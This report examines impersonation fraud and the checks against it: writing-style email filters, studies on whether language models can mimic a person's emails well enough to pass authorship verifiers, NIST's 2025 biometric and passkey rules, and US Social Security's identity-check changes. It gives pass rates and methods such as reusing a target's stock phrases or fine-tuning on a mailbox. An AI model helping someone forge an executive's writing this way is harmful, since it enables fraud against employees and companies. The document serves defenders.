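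European rules are making these tests mandatory for some companies. Rantahalvari and colleagues report that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, requires independent testing under CEN/TS 18099. The European Commission (2025) adopted the ETSI standard, with adaptations, for checking people who apply for qualified certificates, which let them sign documents with legal force. Its regulation applies from 19 August 2027. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that providers of such services must complete biometric testing under ETSI's rules by the end of 2026. The two dates may cover different obligations.

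In mid-2026 the European specification CEN/TS 18099 was the only one of its kind in use, and it is provisional, with an initial life of three years. The planned international standard ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on it but was still a working draft, and the laboratory iBeta expected publication in 2027. Both documents exclude the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a product could pass an injection test under either one without anyone checking whether its camera's signatures can be trusted.

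## Email filters that recognise an executive by writing style

An email carries no face or voice, so a clerk who receives one from her chief executive can judge it only by the address, the request and the writing style. Criminals exploit this in business email compromise, where they pose as a senior manager and ask an employee to send money or sensitive data. Trend Micro (2018), a security company, put the average loss at $132,000 per incident. These emails usually contain no link or attachment, so a filter that checks for malicious links and attachments misses them.

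That year the company launched Writing Style DNA, software that learns how an executive writes and flags emails sent in the executive's name that don't match that style.

### What the filter measures and when it acts

A customer first lists its "high-profile users", the people fraudsters are most likely to impersonate. According to Trend Micro's *Using Writing Style Checks to Stop CEO Impersonations*, the software then examines 300 to 500 emails sent by each of them. It measures about 7,000 features of the writing and stores the measurements rather than the text. *Curbing the BEC Problem Using AI and Machine Learning*, published under the company's newer brand name, TrendAI, lists some of these features, including capital letters, short words, punctuation, repeated words, sentence length and blank lines.

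According to Trend Micro, the style check ran last, after other filters had caught most fraudulent emails, and applied only to emails from outside the company sent under a name similar to a listed executive's. If the style didn't match, the recipient got a warning not to act before contacting the executive through the company directory. A match didn't give the sender access to anything. The filter was useful mainly because it prompted the kind of call-back that Fideuram's chairman never made.

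A criminal who has broken into the executive's real mailbox can email colleagues from inside the company. The check as described would not cover those emails, even though writing style would be one of the few clues left that someone else wrote them.

Trend Micro tested the filter on its own executives from January 2018. The company reported that the filter caught 15 extra attempts to impersonate its chief executive, Eva Chen, with no false alarms. More than 60 customers also tried the filter, which caught another 15 attacks at seven of them. Many customers discovered that their executives sometimes wrote to colleagues from personal accounts. An administrator could add those accounts to a list of exceptions.

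These are the company's own figures, and they leave out any forgeries the filter missed. The fraudsters of 2018 also had no easy way to imitate Eva Chen's writing. Most were probably close to the "zero-effort impostors" used in biometric tests, who don't try to imitate their target.

The product was still available in 2026. Trend Micro's online help that July described style analysis for ten languages. In 2018, two of the company's email products included the feature at no extra charge. Customers of its email gateway now need a licence for a second product to use it, and the Standard licence for another Trend Micro email service excludes it.

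### Comparing two emails

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Forensic linguists did this long before email filters did, often by counting function words such as "the", "of" and "if". Writers use these words whatever the subject and seldom think about them.

Suppose an executive has sent this email:

> Tom, I've read the Leeds contract and it's fine. Can you pay them on Friday? If it's late, don't worry, I'll ring them.

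A week later, Tom receives another one in her name:

> Tom, please process the attached invoice today. The payment is urgent and must remain confidential. Kindly confirm once the transfer is complete.

| Feature | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 23 | 22 |
| Words per sentence | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Contractions | 5 | 0 |
| Personal pronouns | 7 | 0 |
| Commas | 3 | 1 |
| Uses of "the" | 1 | 3 |

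To turn these counts into a score, the software needs a measure of how much the executive's own emails vary. Suppose her emails of this length average four contractions and eight words per sentence, each with a standard deviation of two. The second email is then two standard deviations from her average on contractions, but only a third of one on sentence length. A simple verifier averages these distances over all its features and compares the result with a threshold.

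Newer verifiers learn which features of a text help identify its author. LUAR, which several of the experiments below use, is a neural network trained on Reddit posts. It turns a text into a list of 512 numbers, and texts by the same author should get similar lists. The comparison then works as it does for voiceprints.

### Twenty-two words are very few

If one in 20 of the executive's words is "the" and each word is an independent draw, a 22-word email has about a 32% chance of containing no "the". A 2,000-word report would usually contain between 80 and 120, so a count outside that range would be some evidence that someone else wrote it.

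*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured how text length affects LUAR, using blog posts averaging about 200 words. When LUAR compared single posts, it scored two by the same blogger as more alike than two by different bloggers 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it compared sets of five posts, the figure rose to 96%. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) used texts of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which earlier research had identified as the minimum for a reliable judgment.

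The 300 to 500 emails that Trend Micro collects give it a good picture of how the executive writes, but the suspect email may contain little text to compare with them, because a request for a payment can easily fit into three sentences.

### Can a language model write like a particular person?

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this with the writing of 400 ordinary people. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had each model write a new text from the summary. Two verifiers, trained on writing by the same people, then judged whether the new text and the original had the same author. The researchers also ran four of the models without samples.

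| Kind of text | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

About 85% of the imitation emails passed the verifiers even though the model had never seen how the person wrote. Each imitation covered the same subject as the email it was compared with, so the verifiers were probably responding to the shared subject and vocabulary. The pass rate was about 11 percentage points higher when the model had seen the person's style.

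Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, removed this advantage by keeping the content constant. They took one email, one text message and one tweet by outsiders and had GPT-4o rewrite each in the style of every target. They tested four ways of prompting the model against six verifiers. The verifiers rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence. GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than the targets', because real people repeat themselves.

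The verifiers were least confident about emails, and some seem to have been poor at judging them even without imitation. In Zeng and Nini's results, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitation emails than for genuine emails by other people. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails, so it accepted at least four in ten from people who weren't imitating anybody. A filter that did this would be of little use, even if language models were bad at imitating people.

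### Copying the target's own sentences

Newer models did little better in a test by Gupta and Ishihara (2026, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*). They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. For each reviewer, they gave six models three of that person's reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and had them imitate the person in reviews of a different kind of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews. LUAR's threshold was set where it best separated real reviewers from one another. At that setting, it accepted 32.5% of the imitations by Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% of those by Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% of those by Grok 4.1 Fast, and none by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2.

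Gemini did well largely by copying. Under each of two sets of instructions, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, even when it was told not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences from one group of their reviews to another. Gupta and Ishihara therefore give little weight to Gemini's success as evidence that it can imitate style.

A fraudster doesn't need to write original sentences to imitate an executive. An email built from her stock phrases may pass the filter because the phrases are hers. The filter could look for copied sentences, but it might also flag her real emails, since busy people reuse their own sentences. The fraudster would first need some of those real emails, which are harder to get than a recording of her voice.

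Consistent writers were also easier to imitate, a pattern that was statistically significant for five of the six models. The consistency that helps a filter build a clear profile of an executive's writing therefore also makes her easier to impersonate.

### The results depend on the verifier as well as the model

Alperin and colleagues got much higher success rates with much weaker models. They used small models that anyone can download to rewrite other people's stories in the style of five prolific fan fiction writers, then tested the results on a single verifier. Depending on the target and the method, the verifier accepted between 11% and 78% of the stories it should have rejected. Five writers are too few for a general estimate, but the study shows that a verifier can do well on ordinary texts and still be easy to fool.

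Sawant found the opposite when Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, imitated 50 bloggers. LUAR similarity scores averaged 0.76 for two sets of posts by the same blogger and 0.63 for sets by two unrelated bloggers. The best imitations scored 0.51, so they resembled the target's writing less than an unrelated blogger's posts did on average.

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) provides the strongest sign that models are getting better at imitating a person's writing. The researchers used texts such as apologies and wedding vows by 81 people. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each produced 324 short texts, seeing one sample of the person's writing each time. The researchers compared these with another text by the same person that the models had not seen. Two texts by the same person had an average similarity of 0.70. GPT-5.5 reached 0.65 and Opus 0.64, with little copying, while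 drafts by the older o4-mini scored 0.50.

The newer models thus closed 71% to 75% of the gap between o4-mini's drafts and the person's own writing. Some of that gain must come from the sample, since o4-mini was not given one. The scores are averages, so they don't show how many imitations a filter would accept. Newer models have probably become better at imitating short personal texts, but in Gupta and Ishihara's results, most models of late 2025 were still far from passing with longer ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

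All of these tests except Alperin's relied on instructions and a few samples. An attacker with an executive's whole mailbox could instead fine-tune a model, training it further on her emails. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested fine-tuning with famous authors, training ChatGPT on each one's complete works. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred its imitations to those of expert human writers for faithfulness to the author's style. This suggests that tests with five samples understate what a determined attacker could do. It doesn't give a success rate against email filters, because the judges were people and a novelist's collected works are a much richer source than an inbox.

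### When the real executive uses AI

A style filter can also fail without any attacker. If the executive starts drafting her emails with AI, they may no longer match the profile built from her old ones.

The texts that Maier and colleagues used came from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study that asked 81 participants to write some texts alone and to edit AI drafts of others until they sounded like themselves. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own style, but they were still closer to AI writing. Each person's edited texts were also closer to other people's edited texts than to what that person had written alone. Yet the participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style about as well as their unaided writing did.

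Maier and colleagues' scores put the genuine writers and the imitations on the same scale:

| Text compared with the person's own writing | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Another text the person wrote alone | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 imitation, from one sample | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 imitation, from one sample | 0.64 |
| AI draft edited by the person | 0.55 |
| AI draft, unedited | 0.50 |

The imitations resembled the person's unaided writing more than the person's own edited drafts did. GPT-5.5's imitation was closer than the edited draft in 79% of the tasks. A filter with a similarity threshold of 0.6 would reject the average genuine text written with AI help and accept the average forgery. Lowering the threshold enough to accept the genuine text would let in even more forgeries.

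Neither study measured a false alarm rate, and people may edit wedding vows differently from an email about an invoice. But updating the profile would not easily fix the problem, because if the executive's recent emails all began as AI drafts, the new profile will describe a style she shares with many other people. Checking for AI-written text wouldn't help much either, because it would flag her emails as well as the fraudster's.

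Trend Micro's design limits the harm from false alarms because it doesn't check emails sent from an executive's normal work account. A false alarm can occur only when she writes from another account, and a phone call is enough to resolve it. A system that checked every message, or locked people out when their style changed, would cause much more trouble.

### Typing rhythm and formal logins

Typing rhythm is a related signal that measures how someone enters text rather than which words they choose. Software records how long the user holds down each key and how long they take to reach the next. A language model that imitates the user's vocabulary does not capture these timings. But someone who recorded them could program a computer to send keystrokes with similar timing, and the service would then have to distinguish these from real typing.

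Typing rhythm also disappears when the user dictates or pastes in an AI draft. An email doesn't include it, so the recipient's filter can't use it. It is useful only to a service that can record the user's typing, such as a bank's website.

Typing rhythm is a more practical login check than writing style. A person can type a familiar password in a few seconds, which gives the software a dozen or so timings to compare. Software that checks writing style would need a few hundred words of fresh prose, and few people would write that much to log in. Writing style has never become a common login check, and has mainly been used to flag suspicious messages or help investigators afterwards.

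### Impersonation before language models

None of the frauds described so far is known to have depended on an AI imitation of someone's writing. The forged WhatsApp messages at Fideuram had a familiar tone, but the reports of AI use in that case concern the lawyer's voice. An AI imitation of writing would be hard to identify, since a forged email doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it.

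People were imitating each other's writing before generative AI. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife, Debbie, during a trip around the world and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists who later examined the emails found that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

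## The 2025 US standard that bans voice matching and ties faces to a device

Voiceprint systems, selfie checks and style filters all measure how closely a sample resembles a particular person. In July 2025 NIST published login rules for the US government that rely much less on resemblance. They forbid voice comparison and accept a face or fingerprint only together with a device the user holds.

The rules are in SP 800-63-4, the fourth revision of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*. NIST says replacing the 2017 version took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. Part A covers identity proofing and part B covers authentication.

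### Who has to follow it

NIST wrote the guidelines under a federal information security law. They set minimum requirements for federal agencies' systems, except national security systems. They are voluntary for everyone else, so a US bank that matches its customers' voices is not violating them.

Organisations outside the federal government still have reasons to follow the standard. A supplier that wants federal customers has to build a product that meets it, and has little reason to build a second one for other customers. Buyers also find it easier to ask for conformity than to write their own specification.

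The label doesn't guarantee good service, though. Two civil liberties groups, EPIC and ACLU (2023), told NIST that during the pandemic state agencies had rushed to adopt ID.me, an identity service sold as meeting the earlier version. People claiming unemployment benefits had to upload documents and take selfies. If the software failed, they waited hours in an online queue to speak to a person.

### What part B requires and what it only recommends

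NIST writes SHALL for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation. An agency can ignore a SHOULD and still conform. These are the main rules on biometrics in part B:

| Subject | SHALL | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Never compare voices | |
| Second factor | Use a biometric only with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key | |
| Alternative | Always offer a way to log in without a biometric | |
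| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group | |
| False non-match rate | | Below 5% |
| Forgeries shown to the sensor | Detect them for faces | Detect them for fingerprints and irises; accept fewer than 7% |
| Where matching happens | If on a central server, authenticate the sensor or the user's device before capture | Match on the user's own device |

The limit on false matches applies to each demographic group, not just to the average across all users. A system fails if it falsely matches one stranger in 5,000 among women with dark skin, even if the rate among most users is one in 20,000. NIST also requires a single threshold for everyone, so the operator has to raise it until the group with the highest false match rate is within the limit, and the system will then turn away more genuine users in every group.

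The rule requiring a physical authenticator as a second factor does the most to stop forgers, because they also need the victim's phone. Without that rule, a forger could simply keep trying, since a system with forgery detection may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it has to slow the user down. If each forgery had a 7% chance, ten independent attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. Repeated attempts with one forgery aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a bank wouldn't want to rely on that.

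Temoshok and colleagues limit biometrics partly because the false match rate doesn't measure deliberate impersonation. They also note that a match is probable but never certain, that biometrics aren't secret, that few systems can revoke them, and that storing them in central databases creates new privacy risks.

None of these reasons is specific to voices. The standard states the ban in a single sentence, without explanation, in a passage on detecting forgeries. The August 2024 public draft by Temoshok and colleagues did not include the ban, and it only recommended forgery detection, even for faces. NIST may have concluded that detectors could handle fake faces but not cloned voices, which would fit the poor results of speech detectors on unfamiliar generators.

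Most bank phone lines would have failed the standard even without the ban, because a bank can't authenticate the microphone in a caller's telephone. The ban matters more for apps that record the customer's voice on a registered phone. Part A still lists voiceprints among the traits that a service may compare with official records during identity proofing. This may be an oversight with little practical effect, since few identity documents include a voiceprint.

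The final text also changed how agencies should test for forgeries. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) had warned NIST that the usual tests missed the weaknesses of current products, and favoured evaluations in which an examiner actively looks for them. NIST added such evaluations to the final version, but downgraded the testing rule from a requirement (SHALL) to a recommendation (SHOULD).

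### A biometrics company objects

BIO-key, which sells biometric systems, objected to the second-factor rule in an earlier draft of the standard. It argued that buying and replacing a device for every user costs too much, especially where many people share a few workstations. It also accused the FIDO Alliance, whose founding members included makers of security keys and chips, of promoting the rule to protect their sales.

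BIO-key's best point is that matching on a phone lets people share access. The owner of a phone can usually add a friend's fingerprint to it, and the service will then accept the friend. A central database that compares each user with the person who enrolled would catch this. Part B acknowledges that few technical controls can stop users who deliberately share their credentials. An employer worried about staff clocking in for each other might reasonably prefer central matching.

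BIO-key also argued that biometrics depend on integrity rather than secrecy, so a face can be public as long as the system can be sure that the sample came from a living person at a genuine sensor. That could work at a guarded office entrance with the employer's own scanner. It is much harder when the sample comes from a stranger's phone or laptop, where an injection attack can replace the camera's picture.

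### How a passkey uses a face without sending it

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a user's device holds for one particular service. It comes in two halves: a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. When a customer sets up a passkey with her bank, her phone creates both and sends the bank the public key. Logging in then works like this:

1. The bank sends the phone a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
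2. The phone checks the address of the site that is asking and looks for a key made for that address.
3. The phone asks the customer for her face, finger or PIN, and checks it against data stored on the phone.
4. If the check succeeds, the phone signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

The bank never receives the face, so a thief can't get in by sending it a perfect live copy. The bank requires a signature on a new number, called a challenge, and a video can't produce that signature. The thief can't reuse an earlier signature either, because each login has a different challenge. A challenge must have at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values.

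The fake face is useful only in front of the customer's own phone, so a thief would have to steal each victim's phone and fool its sensor. NIST recommends matching on the device partly because attacks on a central system can reach many more accounts.

The address check protects the customer from phishing, where a fake website collects login details. If she follows a link to a convincing copy of the bank's site, her phone has no key for that address. A code sent by text message doesn't protect her in this way, because she can type it into the fake site and the thief can enter it on the real one within seconds.

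Part B defines three assurance levels. At level 2, which requires two factors, a service must offer at least one phishing-resistant method, but users may choose a weaker one. Level 3 requires a phishing-resistant method and a key that software cannot copy from the device. Many passkeys sync between a user's devices through a cloud account, which makes them easier to replace but rules them out at level 3. A thief who takes over the cloud account may be able to copy the keys.

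A passkey also doesn't affect what the customer does after logging in. In *Authentication does not equal authorization*, White (2026) distinguishes confirming who logged in from confirming what they intended. Passkeys would not have stopped the fraud at Fideuram, where the real executives arranged the payments.

### Opening the account

A passkey shows that the holder of a registered device has come back, but the bank still depends on identity proofing to establish that the right person registered it.

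Part A tackles forged media directly. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that every kind of remote identity proofing is vulnerable to it in some way, including live video interviews. A service that checks people remotely must:

- look for signs that the media did not come from a genuine sensor, such as a virtual camera or a program imitating a phone;
- analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery;
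- test its detection software on real and forged media, and record how many forgeries it misses;
- send the data only over authenticated, protected channels.

If a staff member conducts the check by video, the service must also train them to spot clues such as delays and mismatched skin tones, and must make random requests of the applicant. NIST suggests, for example, asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face, although covering the face made one face-swapping tool harder to detect in the Brno experiment.

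The standard recommends, but does not require, authenticating the camera, searching for traces of known AI tools, and having staff review the software's decisions. Cowie, commenting for the face-recognition company iProov, pointed out that people who compare faces are biased too, and that bias in software is easier to measure and reduce.

Part A sets no limit on how many injected deepfakes a system may miss. The service must document its miss rate and disclose it on request to the organisations that rely on its checks, which can decide whether it is acceptable. For forgeries shown to the camera, part A makes the 7% ceiling a requirement. It allows document checks to accept up to 10% of forged documents.

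The document limit matters most when a criminal has put his own portrait on a stolen identity card, because the face checks won't stop him. The service must also confirm the name and other details with a reliable source, but those details are genuine on a stolen card.

### Losing the phone

When a customer loses her only device, the service has to verify her identity without it. Part B recognises four ways to recover an account: a code she saved earlier, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, or repeated identity proofing. For an account at level 2, she needs codes from two different methods, one code plus another registered factor, or repeated proofing. A thief who has taken over her phone line can intercept a code sent to it, but can't recover the account with that code alone.

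Passkeys make a face swap useless at login, but it can become useful again when a service repeats identity proofing to recover an account. If the service kept a photo from the first check, it may simply compare the customer's face with that photo, possibly over the internet. NIST requires the service to notify the customer of every recovery, which may alert her to a theft but won't necessarily prevent it.

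Part B also allows recovery through a conversation with staff, as long as the service analyses the risk and documents the method. Many employers do this through a help desk. Staff have to decide whether the caller is really an employee who has lost a phone, often from only a voice and a few personal details.

In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, the American consumer goods company Clorox alleged that in August 2023 an attacker had repeatedly phoned its help desk, run by the IT company Cognizant, and posed as an employee. According to the complaint, which quotes from the calls, staff gave the caller new passwords and reset additional login checks without verifying who he was. Clorox put the damage from the resulting cyberattack at about $380 million. Cognizant disputed the claim, saying that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it did not manage Clorox's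 cybersecurity.

According to Clorox, the attacker didn't need a cloned voice because nobody tried to verify him. Passkeys would not have helped if the same staff could replace them on request. A stricter help desk might call the employee back on a registered number, but an employee who has lost her phone can't answer. It might instead ask her manager to vouch for her, but then the manager has to judge whether a voice or a face on a screen is hers.

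Employers seem less worried than these problems suggest they should be. In a survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, published in the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 89% were confident they could restore access when an employee lost a passkey. Of those, 40% relied partly on managers or colleagues to verify the person. But the survey measured confidence in letting the right employee back in, and an organisation can do that well and still let in impostors.

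### Why Amazon and Google gave up on voice recognition

In May 2025 Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Connect Voice ID, one of the products that Kassis and Hengartner had fooled with altered clones. It planned to end support on 20 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). Two months after Amazon's announcement, Google removed all references to its Speaker ID product from its website.

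NIST's ban is unlikely to have caused Amazon's decision, because the decision came before the final standard and the last public draft did not mention a ban. Matt Smallman, a consultant interviewed in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), thought deepfakes were only part of the reason. He described the two companies' products as cheap and "good enough" but lacking features that big banks needed, including detection of synthetic speech. As voice clones improved, the risk to the companies' reputations made it easier to leave. Mitchell adds that voice recognition had always been a niche business, held back by cost and privacy law. Another consultant, Simon Marchand, told Biometric Update that Amazon had invested too little and lacked the expertise.

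Some customers kept using voice matching after the sellers left the market. Amazon recommended a specialist company, Pindrop, and offered a way to transfer voiceprints to it. Pindrop sells both voice recognition and deepfake detection, and had recently passed $100 million in revenue.

Microsoft became the largest supplier in 2022 by buying Nuance, which then had 80% to 90% of the market. In 2025 Smallman was 95% sure that Nuance's product would "look very different, or be gone" within five years. On 13 August 2026, Microsoft announced voice authentication for its call-centre software, with a public preview from 31 August. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) describes the feature as working with both human staff and AI agents. Companies can choose to add one-time codes and security questions.

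Nuance's *Now is the perfect time for voice biometrics* defends voice matching by criticizing the alternatives. It argues that security questions are weak because criminals can buy billions of personal records, and that NIST has not supported text messages as a secure channel since 2016. The first argument is sound, and part A forbids the use of such questions to verify identity. The second overstates NIST's position. Part B still permits codes sent over the telephone network if the service warns users of the risk, offers another method and plans for a possible ban. NIST therefore treats text messages as poor but tolerable, while it bans voice matching.

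Smallman suggested that telephone companies, which already authenticate the devices on their networks, could share the result with banks. A bank would then have better evidence that a call came from the customer's registered phone, without comparing voices.

### Other regulators and the spread of passkeys

Bank regulators elsewhere have also moved towards devices, though some still accept voice recognition. European Union rules in force since 2019 require two different kinds of factor for most online payments and link each approval to a specific amount and payee. That link addresses White's point about intention, at least when criminals try to alter a payment. The European Banking Authority's 2019 opinion on those rules accepts voice recognition as a possible factor, so a European bank could combine it with a registered phone, which a US agency could not do. In Singapore, the central bank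 and the banking association announced in July 2024 that major retail banks would stop using one-time codes to log in customers who had set up a digital token on their phones.

Japanese securities firms are interested in passkeys as a defence against phishing, according to ケータイ Watch's *「パスキー」導入企業・サービスが120を突破、フィッシング詐欺抑止に証券会社から注目* (2026). By December 2026, more than 120 companies and services in Japan offered them, over twice as many as a year earlier.

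The FIDO Alliance estimated that people worldwide were using about 3 billion passkeys in October 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025). The alliance's 2026 report gives a figure of 5 billion. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account. The alliance exists to promote this technology, and people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with it than most.

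Figures for actual logins are lower. Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager, found that passkeys accounted for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that passkey logins in Dashlane's data had doubled. At work, 57% of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance's survey still relied mainly on methods vulnerable to phishing, while 30% relied mainly on passkeys. Even among security professionals, 43% still used passwords to log in to work, according to *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026).

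A passkey does little for security while the old password still works, because an attacker can steal the password instead. To get the full benefit, a bank has to switch off the password and any voice check that opens the same account, and give customers without a suitable device another way to access their accounts.

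## US Social Security's move from telephone checks to office visits

People who can't log in with a device often have to prove who they are in person. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, disability and survivors' benefits to about 70 million people, decided to stop verifying identity by telephone for some common requests. It narrowed the plan several times over the following months. In its filings, SSA estimated how many people would have to travel to an office and how long they would wait there.

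### From a ban to a one-time code

Social Security Administration (SSA) staff used to check a caller's identity by asking questions and comparing the answers with the agency's records. On 12 March, in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025), SSA said it would stop accepting this check for changes of bank account, which beneficiaries would have to make through their online account or at an office. All other telephone services would stay the same.

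Six days later, the agency extended the rule to new benefit claims in *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes* (2025). From 31 March, people who couldn't use the online service could start a claim by telephone, but SSA would not complete it until they had proved their identity in person.

On 26 March SSA exempted claims for disability benefits, Medicare and income support for poor older and disabled people from the office-visit requirement, and postponed its start to 14 April, according to *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). From that date, SSA let people make the remaining claims by telephone too. Software screened those claims for signs of fraud, and only people whose claims it flagged had to visit an office.

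SSA kept the restriction on bank account changes, but in late April it again let people make them by phone if they could also go online. The caller joins a queue, and a staff member calls back. The caller then logs in to their online Social Security account, generates an eight-digit code that is valid for three hours, and reads it to the staff member.

In July SSA planned to require the code for four more telephone services: changing an address, checking on a claim, and getting a benefit letter or a tax form. After objections, it called the code "entirely optional" for these services, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *SSA to make planned ID checks for additional phone transactions ‘entirely optional’* (2025).

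SSA last set out the rules in detail in March, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and does not appear to have announced a change since. Only bank account changes need the stricter check. Beneficiaries can change their account details online, by telephone with the code, at an office, or through a bank that sends the new details directly to SSA. The government's approval for the code ran until 30 June 2026, and SSA had applied to renew it.

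### Stolen answers, not cloned voices

SSA said it distrusted its questions because criminals had become "increasingly capable of obtaining the answers". It considered bank account changes especially risky because a thief who makes one receives the victim's benefits. In its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, which replies to public comments, the agency reported a "concerning spike" in such thefts during 2023 and 2024, increasingly by telephone.

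SSA did not cite AI, voice cloning or deepfakes in any of these announcements and filings. The old check did not compare the caller's voice with anything, so a thief needed the victim's personal details and had little use for a cloned voice. One employee told Nextgov/FCW that SSA used the voice security company Pindrop to look for fraud on its calls, but this does not show that cloned voices prompted the new rules.

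The replacement may be more exposed to AI than the questions were. To open an online account, a person has to upload an identity document and take a selfie, so a thief with a stolen card and a face swap might get through. The code has an older weakness. SSA asks callers to read it aloud, but one commenter pointed out that text messages with login codes include a warning never to share them. The agency replied that the on-screen instructions are to give the code only to the SSA employee the customer is speaking with. But a customer expecting a call back can't easily tell whether the caller is that employee.

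### How much fraud the agency found

SSA said that about 40% of direct deposit fraud, in which a thief redirects someone's benefits to another account, involved a call to the agency. An engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, turned this into a claim that fraudsters made 40% of the calls about changing bank details. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports that Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance repeated versions of the engineer's claim.

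The two statements are very different. According to an SSA estimate that commenters quoted, thieves redirected the payments of about 2,000 beneficiaries in 2023. If 40% of those cases involved a call, about 800 thefts happened by telephone. SSA now expects about 2.6 million requests a year to change bank details by telephone or in person, so roughly one request in 3,300 would have led to a theft by telephone. The figures come from different years and leave out failed attempts, but no plausible correction would bring the share of requests that are fraudulent near 40%.

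The agency's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, said direct deposit fraud cost "over $100 million a year", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Social Security partially walks back who needs to visit offices in person* (2025). That is less than 0.01% of the $1.5 trillion SSA pays out. It is also hard to reconcile with 2,000 victims, who would each have lost an average of $50,000, more than two years of average benefits. Either the fraud grew sharply after 2023 or the two figures count different things.

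The evidence of fraud in new claims was much weaker. An internal SSA document from May 2025, which Nextgov/FCW obtained, covered more than 110,000 telephone claims. The fraud-check software had flagged fewer than 1% of them, and only two had a high probability of being fraudulent. The agency had been holding each claim for three days to run the check, which slowed retirement claim processing by 25%. It dropped the hold that month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025).

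The software could have missed a thief who had all the right details, so there may have been more than two frauds. Still, SSA's own screening found almost nothing to justify its plan to make all these claimants go online or to an office.

SSA defended its separate checks on bank account changes by saying that between 29 March and 26 April 2025, people had failed a security check while trying to change the account for more than 20,000 Social Security numbers. Up to 72% did not try again, which a spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate. The agency estimated that it had saved $19.9 million.

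Giving up is poor evidence of fraud. In its projections for 2026, SSA assumes that 79% of people who want to change their bank details will not use the code, and it doesn't suppose that they are criminals. The savings also look too high. If they came from the same four weeks, they would total about $260 million a year, more than twice what Dudek said the agency was losing through all channels.

### Where the estimate of two million visits comes from

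The first estimate of extra office visits appeared in an internal memo of March 2025 about the plan to check the identity of everyone who claimed by telephone. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo predicted 75,000 to 85,000 more visitors a week. Later estimates, which come from SSA's own filings, changed with the plan. In *Social Security Service Restrictions Burden Seniors With Long, Unnecessary Travel*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposed the restrictions, cites an SSA figure of 1.93 million more visits a year.

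| Estimate | Requests covered | Expected visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 memo | Benefit claims by telephone | about 4 million |
| Figure cited by CBPP | Mainly bank account changes | 1.93 million |
| July 2025 notice | Bank account changes | 1,729,045 |
| July 2025 plan, later made optional | Bank account changes and four other services | 3,445,360 |
| March 2026 notice | Bank account changes | 2,084,532 |

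These numbers are less exact than they look. SSA split the requests it handled by telephone according to how it expected people to respond. In the July plan, set out in *Justification for the Non-Substantive Change for 0960-0846 (Expansion in Scope)*, the number of expected visitors almost equals the 3,446,050 people expected to use the code. The number expected to fail with the code is exactly 6% of that figure, and the number expected to use it at an office is exactly 10%. SSA apparently assumed round percentages rather than measuring what callers did.

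Callers successfully used the code more than 24,000 times in the seven weeks to 15 June 2025, a rate of about 180,000 a year. SSA nevertheless projected about 530,000 uses for 2026. It had since improved the service with trained staff and a separate queue, but if use does not triple, more people than projected will need another way to verify their identity.

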